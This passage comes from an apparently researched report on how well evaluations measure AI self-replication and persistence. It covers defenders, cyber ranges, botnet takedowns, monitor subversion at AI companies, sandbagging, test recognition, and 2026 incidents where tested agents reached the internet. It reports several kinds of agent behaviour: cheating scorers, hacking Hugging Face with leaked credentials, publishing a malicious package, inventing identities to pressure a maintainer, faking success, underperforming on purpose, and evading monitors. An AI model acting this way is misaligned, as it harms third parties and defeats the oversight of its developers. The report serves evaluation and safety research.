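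Failure on a persistence task can also mislead, because the tasks require a robust deployment, whereas a population of copies can survive with fragile ones if it replaces them faster than they fail. An agent that can't keep one server running for a month might still persist by moving to a new one every week, if it is good at the earlier steps.

### Who could act against the copies

Several kinds of organisation could interfere with a real population, and each would see a different part of it.

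| Defender | What it can observe | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting provider | Account details, payments, traffic volumes, complaints about a server | The server, the account and any accounts it can link to it |
| Security team at a company the agent has broken into | Logs, unfamiliar programs, busy chips, outgoing data | Copies on the company's own machines |
| Bank, card network or stablecoin issuer | Payments and links between accounts | Payments, or the use of an account or tokens |
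| Company that serves the model through an API | The agent's requests and the model's replies | Every copy that uses the accounts it identifies |
| Police and courts | Records from the others, where the law allows | Servers and internet addresses within their jurisdiction, and human accomplices |

No single defender sees all of an agent's copies. A hosting company might see a small software firm that pays its bills, and the bank might see the same firm paying for hosting. To discover that copies of one agent run forty such firms, somebody has to combine these records, and they usually need a reason to start looking, such as unusual traffic. In July 2026, for example, AISI's security team noticed unexpected data transfers leaving its research systems during a test and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

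The company serving a model has the clearest view of what an agent does with it, but an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own server has no such company monitoring it. This matters more as open models improve. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

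### Cyber ranges with nobody defending them

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people or AI agents can practise attacks and defence. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours to complete. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

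The ranges test attack rather than persistence, but they are relevant because a replicating agent that loses one server may have to break into another. AISI warns that the ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders or defensive software and don't penalize models for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has access to them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covers results published in May, which included six successes in ten attempts. AISI cautioned that these results did not show how models would perform against defended companies.

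The missing penalty may affect these scores a good deal. Each attempt at "The Last Ones" had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found that larger budgets helped seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, performance rose by about the same amount, with no sign of a plateau. An agent on an undefended range can improve its score by trying one thing after another, but in a defended network each extra attempt also gives somebody another chance to notice, so a larger budget might help much less.

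AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that watches individual machines for intruders. As of late October 2026, it does not appear to have announced results from such a range.

### Adding a live defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent against the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders could strengthen the machines' security, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. Some networks contained flags, which are markers hidden on the machines for the attacker to find. In others, the researchers counted the machines the attacker gained full control of.

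| Network in the test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, most effective defence | All flags captured | None |
| 30 machines, most effective defence | All flags captured | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | None |
| Company network, Claude Opus 4.6 defending | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 of 13 |
| Company network, smaller model defending | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |

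The last two rows show that detecting an intruder does not guarantee removing it. The smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it never replaced the network's login credentials, and it locked itself out of a system it was supposed to protect. The earlier retry formula treats detection and shutdown as one event with probability d, so a defender like this would have a low d despite its fast detection.

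These results are good evidence that an agent's score on an undefended range can greatly overstate what it would achieve against defenders who respond. They are weaker evidence of how much of the difference came from defenders responding to the attack, because the defenders also closed security holes before the attacker reached them. The sessions on the first two networks lasted only an hour. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has an interest in the smaller model's performance, or for the firm that supplied the military and company networks.

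Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will remain difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders both benefit from that progress. This is plausible in a test where both sides always have a good model, but a replicating agent could choose among targets, and many organisations have no AI defender and few security staff.

An agent might also survive against one defender because of that defender's particular habits. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) suggests a way to address this, although it evaluates defenders, not attackers. The researchers varied the attacker's strategy and the network's layout, and added simulated users whose ordinary activity could hide an attack or cause false alarms. The defenders learned in a simulator and then ran on a computer without a specialised AI chip, so this kind of defence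 need not be expensive. Five people with experience of reading security logs attempted the same task, too few for a reliable comparison. A persistence test could use the whole design but would need to run for much longer.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

In METR's Frontier Risk Report, the defender is the AI company itself, which is determined and has every reason to act. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded, as summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), that the companies' own agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, as mentioned earlier. It also concluded that these agents could not have hidden a large deployment once the company was actively investigating, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

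METR based these conclusions on benchmark results, open-ended challenges, reports of past incidents and private information from the companies. It did not observe a company tracking down a real rogue deployment. One of its researchers, David Rein, also worked inside Anthropic and acted as a misaligned model would. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but he could plan in private. METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor can often read their equivalent of those notes.

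The models were also bad at working out how to subvert monitoring, which Rein was doing for them. He compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart, according to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reviewed METR's findings. Agents gave incoherent justifications and disguised commands in ways that made them more conspicuous. Rein expected a misaligned model at Anthropic to be caught within days, or weeks at most, if it tried anything substantial. It would have to avoid raising suspicion in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and then keep all these records consistent during an investigation.

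Wiblin says an agent could take only enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the model weights, so an agent that found unmonitored chips would still have to persuade somebody to let it run a copy of itself on them.

METR's second conclusion is stronger evidence about rogue deployments inside companies than about a population of copies already scattered across many hosts. The models' poor judgement about how defenders think would be a handicap anywhere, but investigators would be in a much worse position outside a company. An AI company owns the machines, keeps the logs and can switch everything off, while a hosting provider sees only its own customer's activity and has to ask other firms, sometimes in other countries, about copies hosted elsewhere.

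The judgement also concerns the models of February and March 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and developers have since released considerably more capable models.

### What happened to botnets

Police and technology companies have decades of experience with botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The table lists three well-documented cases, with the sizes the US Department of Justice published when it announced each operation.

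| Botnet | Infected computers | Time in operation before disruption | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million | Almost three years, to June 2014 | A new variant appeared within about six weeks |
| Emotet | 1.6 million over nearly ten months | About seven years, to January 2021 | It returned after about ten months |
| Qakbot | More than 700,000 | About 15 years, to August 2023 | New attacks began in under four months |

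Investigators took over the Emotet and Qakbot control systems and used them to send the infected computers software that removed or disabled the malware. The GameOver Zeus botnet was harder to disrupt because its computers passed instructions to one another, so there was no single control server to seize. The FBI and its partners still redirected the computers to a server they controlled.

Less encouragingly, these botnets ran for years before each takedown, but nobody was pursuing them at full strength throughout, so those years don't show how fast defenders can act. The cases are also unrepresentative because police choose large, harmful botnets. Small ones may disappear sooner or never attract an operation.

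All three came back because people who had the code, or could get it, were still free. Arresting the operators can end a botnet, but each surviving copy of a capable, replicating AI agent would itself be an operator, with the code and perhaps the skill to rebuild.

### Hidden copies and the resources that expose them

A few surviving copies can rebuild the population. Suppose, for illustration, that a coordinated operation has an independent 99% chance of removing each of 100 copies. It would have a 37% chance of removing them all, and on average one copy would remain. If the population then doubled every month, one copy would become 100 in less than seven months. Repeating the operation once a year would hold the population down only if the population took longer than about 1.8 months to double.

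Evidence that exposes one copy could also expose others that run similar software or use the same suppliers, so real copies would not be independent. A population of copies that varied its methods would be harder to remove, but varying them well requires understanding defenders, an ability METR found lacking.

Those who expect defenders to prevail point out that an AI agent needs far more computing power than botnet malware, which can run on an ordinary office computer and use almost none of its capacity. If every computer in the Qakbot botnet had been a copy of an agent running on one H100, renting the chips would have cost about $1.7 billion a month at the median price used earlier. If each copy had needed eight chips, the total would have been 5.6 million chips, with more than a quarter of the computing power estimated earlier for all AI chips sold since 2022. To reach the size of these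 botnets, an agent would have to buy or steal computing power on the scale of the industry's largest customers.

Trying to earn money exposes an agent in the same way, because it has to deal with strangers who may complain or investigate. The agent may also fail to earn anything. Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in four runs when METR gave it $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. Network traffic is a less dependable clue for defenders, because an agent selling software from a rented server produces much the same traffic as its competitors.

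These arguments are much weaker against a small population. Twenty copies on one chip each would cost about $50,000 a month at the median rate, which would not stand out among a large provider's customers. If the model were open-weight and a person or an honest business paid the bills, no victim would complain and no developer would read its plans. METR took three weeks to notice the theft of its credits. Such a population could plausibly last for months without much skill at hiding. It would be easier to find if it grew or committed crimes, and a population with no other income would probably need to commit crimes.

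Whether defenders could eliminate a replicating agent depends on what share of its copies they could find and how fast the rest could rebuild. Existing persistence tasks measure neither, though the scenario described earlier, in which an automated process periodically scales down an agent's services, comes closest to measuring the speed of rebuilding. Evaluators could go further by letting an agent establish copies across a sandboxed network, having a human security team remove as many as it can find, and timing how long the remaining copies take to recover.

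## Refusing, cheating and recognising the test

Even a persistence test with skilled human defenders would record only what the agent did, which may be less than it can do. In AISI's RepliBench runs, some models claimed to have done work they hadn't, refused after noticing the simulation, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. Others stopped early despite instructions not to.

### How avoidance changes a score

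A false claim of success makes the score too high if evaluators rely on the agent's final message. If they inspect the machine instead, the run counts as a failure, even if the model could have done the work. False claims are common outside replication tests too. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cites them as an example of the most common failures in everyday use.

Stopping early lowers an agent's score, but it would also hold the agent back in the real world, where there might be nobody to tell it to continue. A small change to the scaffold can sometimes raise scores. For example, METR reminds agents to submit their work when they have nearly used up their tokens, and some models' scores jump at that point.

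A model that refuses one step of a task can score far below its ability. Suppose it completes nine of ten steps but refuses the other, which is to write a deceptive email. With all-or-nothing scoring it gets zero, and further attempts don't help if it refuses the same step every time. Someone who fine-tuned away that reluctance might get an agent that completes the whole task.

Outright refusals are easier to count. Palisade's main results leave out the runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 33% of the rest, which is 15% of all its runs. The 15% figure describes the model as released, and the 33% figure is an estimate of how often it could succeed if it never refused.

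That estimate assumes that the refused runs would have gone like the others. Without refusals, the model's success rate could have been anywhere from 15%, if all 46 refused runs had failed, to 71%, if all had succeeded. The two groups could well differ, for instance if the model refused more often when it had a clearer idea of how to proceed. Rewriting refusals so that the run can continue, as Kinniment and colleagues did, avoids this assumption but requires someone to supervise the run.

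Refusals also matter less to a person who can ask again. If GPT-5.4's attempts were independent, its pass@10 would be 79% with refusals and 98% without them.

### Runs that only look successful

A model can also cheat by making a run appear successful without doing the task as intended. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had another model check 385 runs for cheating. The checker flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14. METR rescored the 14 as failures, which cut GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Rescoring 4% of the runs lowered the estimate by more than a quarter, probably because several of them were on long tasks that few runs complete.

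The same checker had caught 95% of the known examples of cheating by earlier models, but it may do worse on new methods. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and obtained the encrypted answers, according to The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*. A scorer that looked only at the answers would have marked them correct.

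The kind of cheating matters for replication. An agent that fakes the evidence of a running copy has not made one, so evaluators should count the run as a failure. But an agent that gets a server by using somebody else's login details has still obtained a server, even if it broke the task's rules. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that auditing agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. Scoring such runs as failures gives a fair measure of the intended skill but discards evidence about other routes to the same resources. Evaluators could report both the official score and how often the agent reached the goal by any means.

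### One agent's score and the model's ability

Elicitation can change a score as much as cheating does. The table shows how METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max varied with decisions unrelated to the model's weights.

| Conditions | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's scaffold, cheating scored as failure | About 2 h 40 min |
| The same, without seven tasks that METR judged faulty | 3 h 28 min |
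| METR's scaffold, cheating scored as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating scored as success, without the faulty tasks | About 5 h 15 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a somewhat different set of tasks | Under 1 h |

Codex, the scaffold from the model's own developer, OpenAI, did worst, perhaps because it was designed for other kinds of work. An evaluator who had tried only Codex would have greatly underestimated the model.

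AISI found similar effects on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with a minimal scaffold. In the past, the newest model with a minimal scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show the difference.

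More computing power helps more on some tasks than on others. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only modest gains after the first five million. On AISI's simulated company networks, models were still improving as they approached 100 million tokens. An evaluator therefore has to check, for each kind of task, whether scores have stopped rising.

Fine-tuning is harder to assess, because Palisade did not use it and AISI often can't. When AISI fine-tuned small open models to persuade people, they rivalled much larger models that had not been trained for persuasion. A model's score on RepliBench's persuasion tasks could therefore understate what a fine-tuned version would achieve.

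A failed test is therefore evidence about one combination of model, scaffold, budget and training. This weakens claims of inability most for open-weight models, because anyone can keep improving the scaffold, increasing the budget and training the model further for years after the evaluation.

### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. AISI confirmed that a prompt can make models sandbag, including open-weight models several generations behind the leading ones. Models can fail on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones, and they fool automated monitors more easily when the task is complex.

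AISI tested two ways of detecting sandbagging. A monitor reads the model's output and written reasoning, while a probe is a classifier trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. With small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, but the monitors got worse as tasks became harder. Both methods were less accurate with a larger model using tools, possibly because they failed to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones. Replication tasks are difficult for both methods because they are long, require tools and produce many honest mistakes.

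AISI ran a monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about an intention to underperform. If the monitor were perfect, the true rate of such reasoning would be unlikely to exceed about 0.11%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases is only 5% (0.9989^2,700 ≈ 0.05). If it caught one case in ten, the limit would be about 1.1%. Both limits apply to the average rate across many models. For a single model that supplied only 100 of the transcripts, the limit would be about 3%, even with a perfect monitor.

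This method also depends on models writing their intentions down. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of how its model o3 came to reason about grading and oversight during training. In one test involving falsifying records, such reasoning appeared in 54.9% of samples late in that training but in 2.7% of samples from the released model. Misbehaviour also fell sharply. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or just stopped writing about it.

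The same analysis includes a case between prompted and spontaneous sandbagging. In a question-and-answer test, o3 learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Nobody told it to do badly, but the released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples. AISI does not describe giving models any such warning in RepliBench. But AI companies publish policies under which dangerous abilities can lead to restrictions, so a future model might infer the same incentive from the task itself.

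A model's motive for underperforming need not be self-interested. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that a model might underperform out of reluctance to behave dishonestly. In current models, this seems a more likely reason for poor work on a fake identity card than a plan to escape restrictions, but either motive would make the score equally misleading. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, but lists the possibility of underestimating them among the limitations of its assessment.

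### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and real sessions and asked which were which. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest scored highest.

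Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how often models would recognise a test without being asked. This holds only if the models answered honestly, which the study did not check. The real sessions also came from public collections and may not resemble those that any one company's models usually handle.

Open-weight models are catching up in their ability to recognise tests. Neo Research, an AI research lab, found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Such models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Palisade's and Anthropic's replication experiments both relied on Chinese open-weight models.

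Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain similar findings. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested far more often than earlier models did, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic also examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during an automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, those states linked a sense of being tested to a particular choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card hardly indicates how those choices changed. Without that information, a reader can't use the 43% figure to correct any other score.

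### What recognition does to behaviour

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding them led to less. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, which reports that misaligned behaviour increased moderately when Anthropic suppressed one internal signal of being tested.

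The effect can differ sharply between successive models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

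OpenAI found the opposite in November 2026, when Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), apparently because many had misjudged its purpose. Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. The matching of tests to real sessions was approximate, but models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still be used to rank them.

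An agent that mistakenly guesses it is being tested can also become bolder. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the July 2026 incident, GLM-5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial capability test and tried creative solutions outside its permitted scope. The researchers doubt that test awareness was the main cause of the behaviour they saw overall.

The rate at which agents try to copy themselves in a sandbox could therefore be higher or lower than the real-world rate. An agent might pass up a chance to copy itself if it thinks evaluators are testing its restraint, but take it if it thinks they are testing its hacking skill.

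### Why simulated banks and clouds are easy to spot

A coding test can use a real repository and real tools, so to the agent it may look just like real work. A simulated bank or cloud provider, however, has to imitate an organisation that the model has probably read a lot about. OpenAI says models increasingly notice clues such as inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test something. A mock provider could easily contain all three. For example, its prices might not match its invoices, its customers might have no history, and an identity check might appear exactly where the task requires one. The request is also a clue, since few real users ask an agent to forge an identity card or copy itself across a network.

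Models don't always comment on such clues. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlling a simulated robot rarely remarked that the environment was simulated, even though the camera images did not look like photographs. But as Li and colleagues note, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognition is a manageable problem for a capability test, because evaluators need the model's best effort and don't need to deceive it. They can tell it that the bank is fake and that nobody will be harmed, which could remove an ethical reason to refuse. This would not stop a model from deliberately hiding its ability, and evaluators would still need fine-tuning or internal probes to rule that out.

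A propensity test depends on the model believing that its actions are real. Developers have tried to make such tests more convincing by building them from records of real work. Anthropic has used its own internal transcripts, and OpenAI has models continue real sessions while another model simulates their tools' responses. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the simulation. Replication is harder to test this way because there are hardly any real cases to work from. Evaluators could instead start from ordinary business sessions in which the agent happens to control a cloud account, and see whether it uses the account to copy itself.

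Even a large test of this kind could be much less informative than it looks. Suppose an agent makes no attempt to replicate in 1,000 simulated sessions. If it believed every session was real, its true rate of attempts would be unlikely to exceed about 0.3%. If it recognised 800 of them as tests and behaved differently in those, only the other 200 would show how it behaves in real use, and the limit would rise to about 1.5%. At that limit, there could be up to about 15,000 attempts in a million real sessions.

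## Evaluations that reached the real internet in 2026

In 2026, agents in several cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations. The evaluators had given them hacking puzzles and had not asked any of them to replicate. The incidents are still relevant to replication because they show how agents performed against live systems and unsuspecting people, which ARA suites mostly simulate.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

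ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in isolated containers and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and got the software they needed from an internal package server.

OpenAI traces the incident to May, when agents in training were given tasks that required files they couldn't access. One agent left a note on the package server asking for a missing file. Others began leaving notes too, and the server became a message board. In late June, agents took administrator control of the server, and their traffic eventually crashed it. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing two days later.

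On 8 July, agents got onto the internet again. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks, and got in using login credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. They went from a single machine to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

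METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's request. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. They found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make its scorer accept the cheat. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

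OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at those seven days, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, so the independent findings don't cover earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. For example, an alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue.

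Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet, and the company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

### Three companies and a software package

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, Claude had got into the production systems of three real organisations (summarised in Miner, 2026, *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*). Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it had access because of a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's partner for these evaluations, and a misunderstanding between the two companies.

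In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* dates the earliest break-in to April, so Anthropic found it roughly three months later, by reading its own transcripts.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor guide to how often Claude would succeed if it tried to attack a real company, because most runs presumably gave it no reason to look beyond the simulation. In one of the incidents, Claude eventually recognised that a system was real and carried on, so the false description of the environment does not fully explain what happened.

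### Fake identities and a real software maintainer

AISI gave its agents internet access to match what a capable human attacker would have. The test compared two simulated networks and involved seven models. In 10 of its 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took them in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

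Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in names and keywords.

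The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened, and AISI's general security monitoring of its systems flagged the activity on 28 July.

### Cases that came to light later

On the day AISI published its report, OpenAI disclosed two further incidents. In one, a model broke into a real website, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

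More disclosures followed in September. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) describes OpenAI's admission that agents had got into Australian and US government databases over the previous few months, after failing to complete their assigned tasks. The Australian case apparently involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI also disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for disclosing such cases.

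Google's Gemini model also hacked three companies, according to a report that Willison (2026) links to and Google confirmed. Several of these incidents took months to emerge, so there may well be others still undiscovered.

| Incident | Agents' internet access | Furthest point reached | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents found a way through | Administrator-level access at Hugging Face | Hugging Face by 16 July and OpenAI on 19 July; agents had been online since 8 July |
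| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Production systems of three organisations; a package that ran on 15 systems | Anthropic in late July; the first break-in was in April |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Malicious code that a maintainer refused | AISI on 28 July; the activity began on 25 July |
| OpenAI and government databases | Apparently available to the agents | Access to Australian and US databases | OpenAI, which reported it in September; the activity took place over the preceding months |

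### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types of activity that reports of "rogue AI" tend to conflate: breaking in, breaking out, full escape, and infiltration by an AI acting as an insider. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery. In October 2026, Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, and that full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical.

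OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and then into Hugging Face. Claude broke into three organisations without having to break out first, because its test environment already had internet access. AISI's agents were allowed onto the internet and never tried to break out of their sandbox. Their most serious attempts to get code into other people's systems failed.

None of these agents achieved full escape, if that means a model keeps running where its developer can't switch it off. OpenAI's agents left a small program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds, but the model that wrote the commands was still running at OpenAI. Once OpenAI stopped the model, the program would have received no new commands.

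The table compares the incidents with the links of the replication sequence.

| Link | Closest the agents came | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Any reported copying of a model's weights |
| Money | Valid credentials for other people's cloud storage | Any income or payment |
| Identity | Invented people with accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | A KYC check |
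| Computing power | Code running on Hugging Face's machines and in another company's rented container | A server the agent rented itself, or a model running on any of these machines |
| Copying | Instructions and tools that later agents reused | A working copy of an agent |
| Persistence | Access that outlasted the agent that first obtained it | Operation without the evaluator's computers |

No account of these incidents describes an agent earning money, passing a KYC check, renting a server or running a lasting copy of itself. None of the agents' tasks required these steps, so this doesn't show that the agents would have failed at them.

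The agents got a lot of computing power without paying for it. Besides the 41 machines at Hugging Face, one agent took over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it to relay its traffic. In May, another agent had used exposed credentials to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's own hosting service. Machines like these could probably run a scaffold that calls a model hosted elsewhere. They would be much less suitable for running a large model themselves, since the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets don't need AI chips.

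Agents often failed to open accounts in 2023, but Mythos 5 created several false identities and kept using them for days. GitHub requires far less from its users than a bank does, so this is evidence only about the easiest kind of sign-up. GitHub has confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, and it helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind.

The incidents are most informative about persistence. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation that used a different model found key material and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program running on the server because they could generate new credentials at any time. At AISI, later agents similarly found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left with instructions. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe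 of rogue AI bots* describes two agents sharing access to GitHub under rules that one of them had proposed, until one locked the other out.

In RepliBench's terms, the agents kept their access to computers after the original run ended. Tests that follow one agent on one machine would miss this. However, the access lasted only because the evaluators kept starting new agents.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, sees the ingredients of a worm in the message board at OpenAI. Agents in isolated sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. If personal assistants could influence one another in the same way by email or chat, a behaviour could spread among them without any weights being copied. But the agents at OpenAI were working on similar tasks, so they had good reason to follow each other's advice. Assistants working for different people would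 have less reason to, unless a message deceived them.

### How well did sandbox abilities carry over?

In this case, the agents' hacking ability carried over well from simulated networks to a real company. OpenAI concluded, in a statement quoted by ITWeb, that these theoretical capabilities "do apply in real-world settings". Hugging Face had a security team and live systems, unlike the undefended ranges on which evaluators measure hacking, but the agents still gained extensive control within a day of first running code there.

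It is much harder to say how often such attacks would succeed. OpenAI mentions various failed attempts but doesn't count them. Companies also have more reason to investigate and disclose an attack that did damage than one that failed, so a list of disclosed incidents will make agents look more successful than they are.

Persuasion carried over less well from simulation to the real internet. Unlike some of RepliBench's simulated people, the maintainer in AISI's incident turned the agent down, even though the agent had days to try, several false identities and detailed knowledge of the project. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. This is only one case, and AISI stresses that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

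The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that tests can understate the risk by scoring each agent separately. On 10 July, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in later runs could use them. Such a test would count the discovery for only one agent, even though hundreds could benefit from it. Crawley and Tanaka's model allows for this kind of pooling.

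On the other hand, the agents didn't have to support themselves. OpenAI supplied their computing power and restarted the test after the July outage. An independent population would have had to pay for its own servers while it was attacking Hugging Face. At the invented ratio we used earlier, twenty agents to a server, 1,200 agents would need 60 servers, which would cost about $39,000 a day at the median rate.

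Researchers disagree about what the incidents imply about agents' propensities. In Stokel-Walker's article *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the incidents to human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes that nobody had authorised. He points out that the companies have failed to prevent this despite enormous financial incentives to do so.

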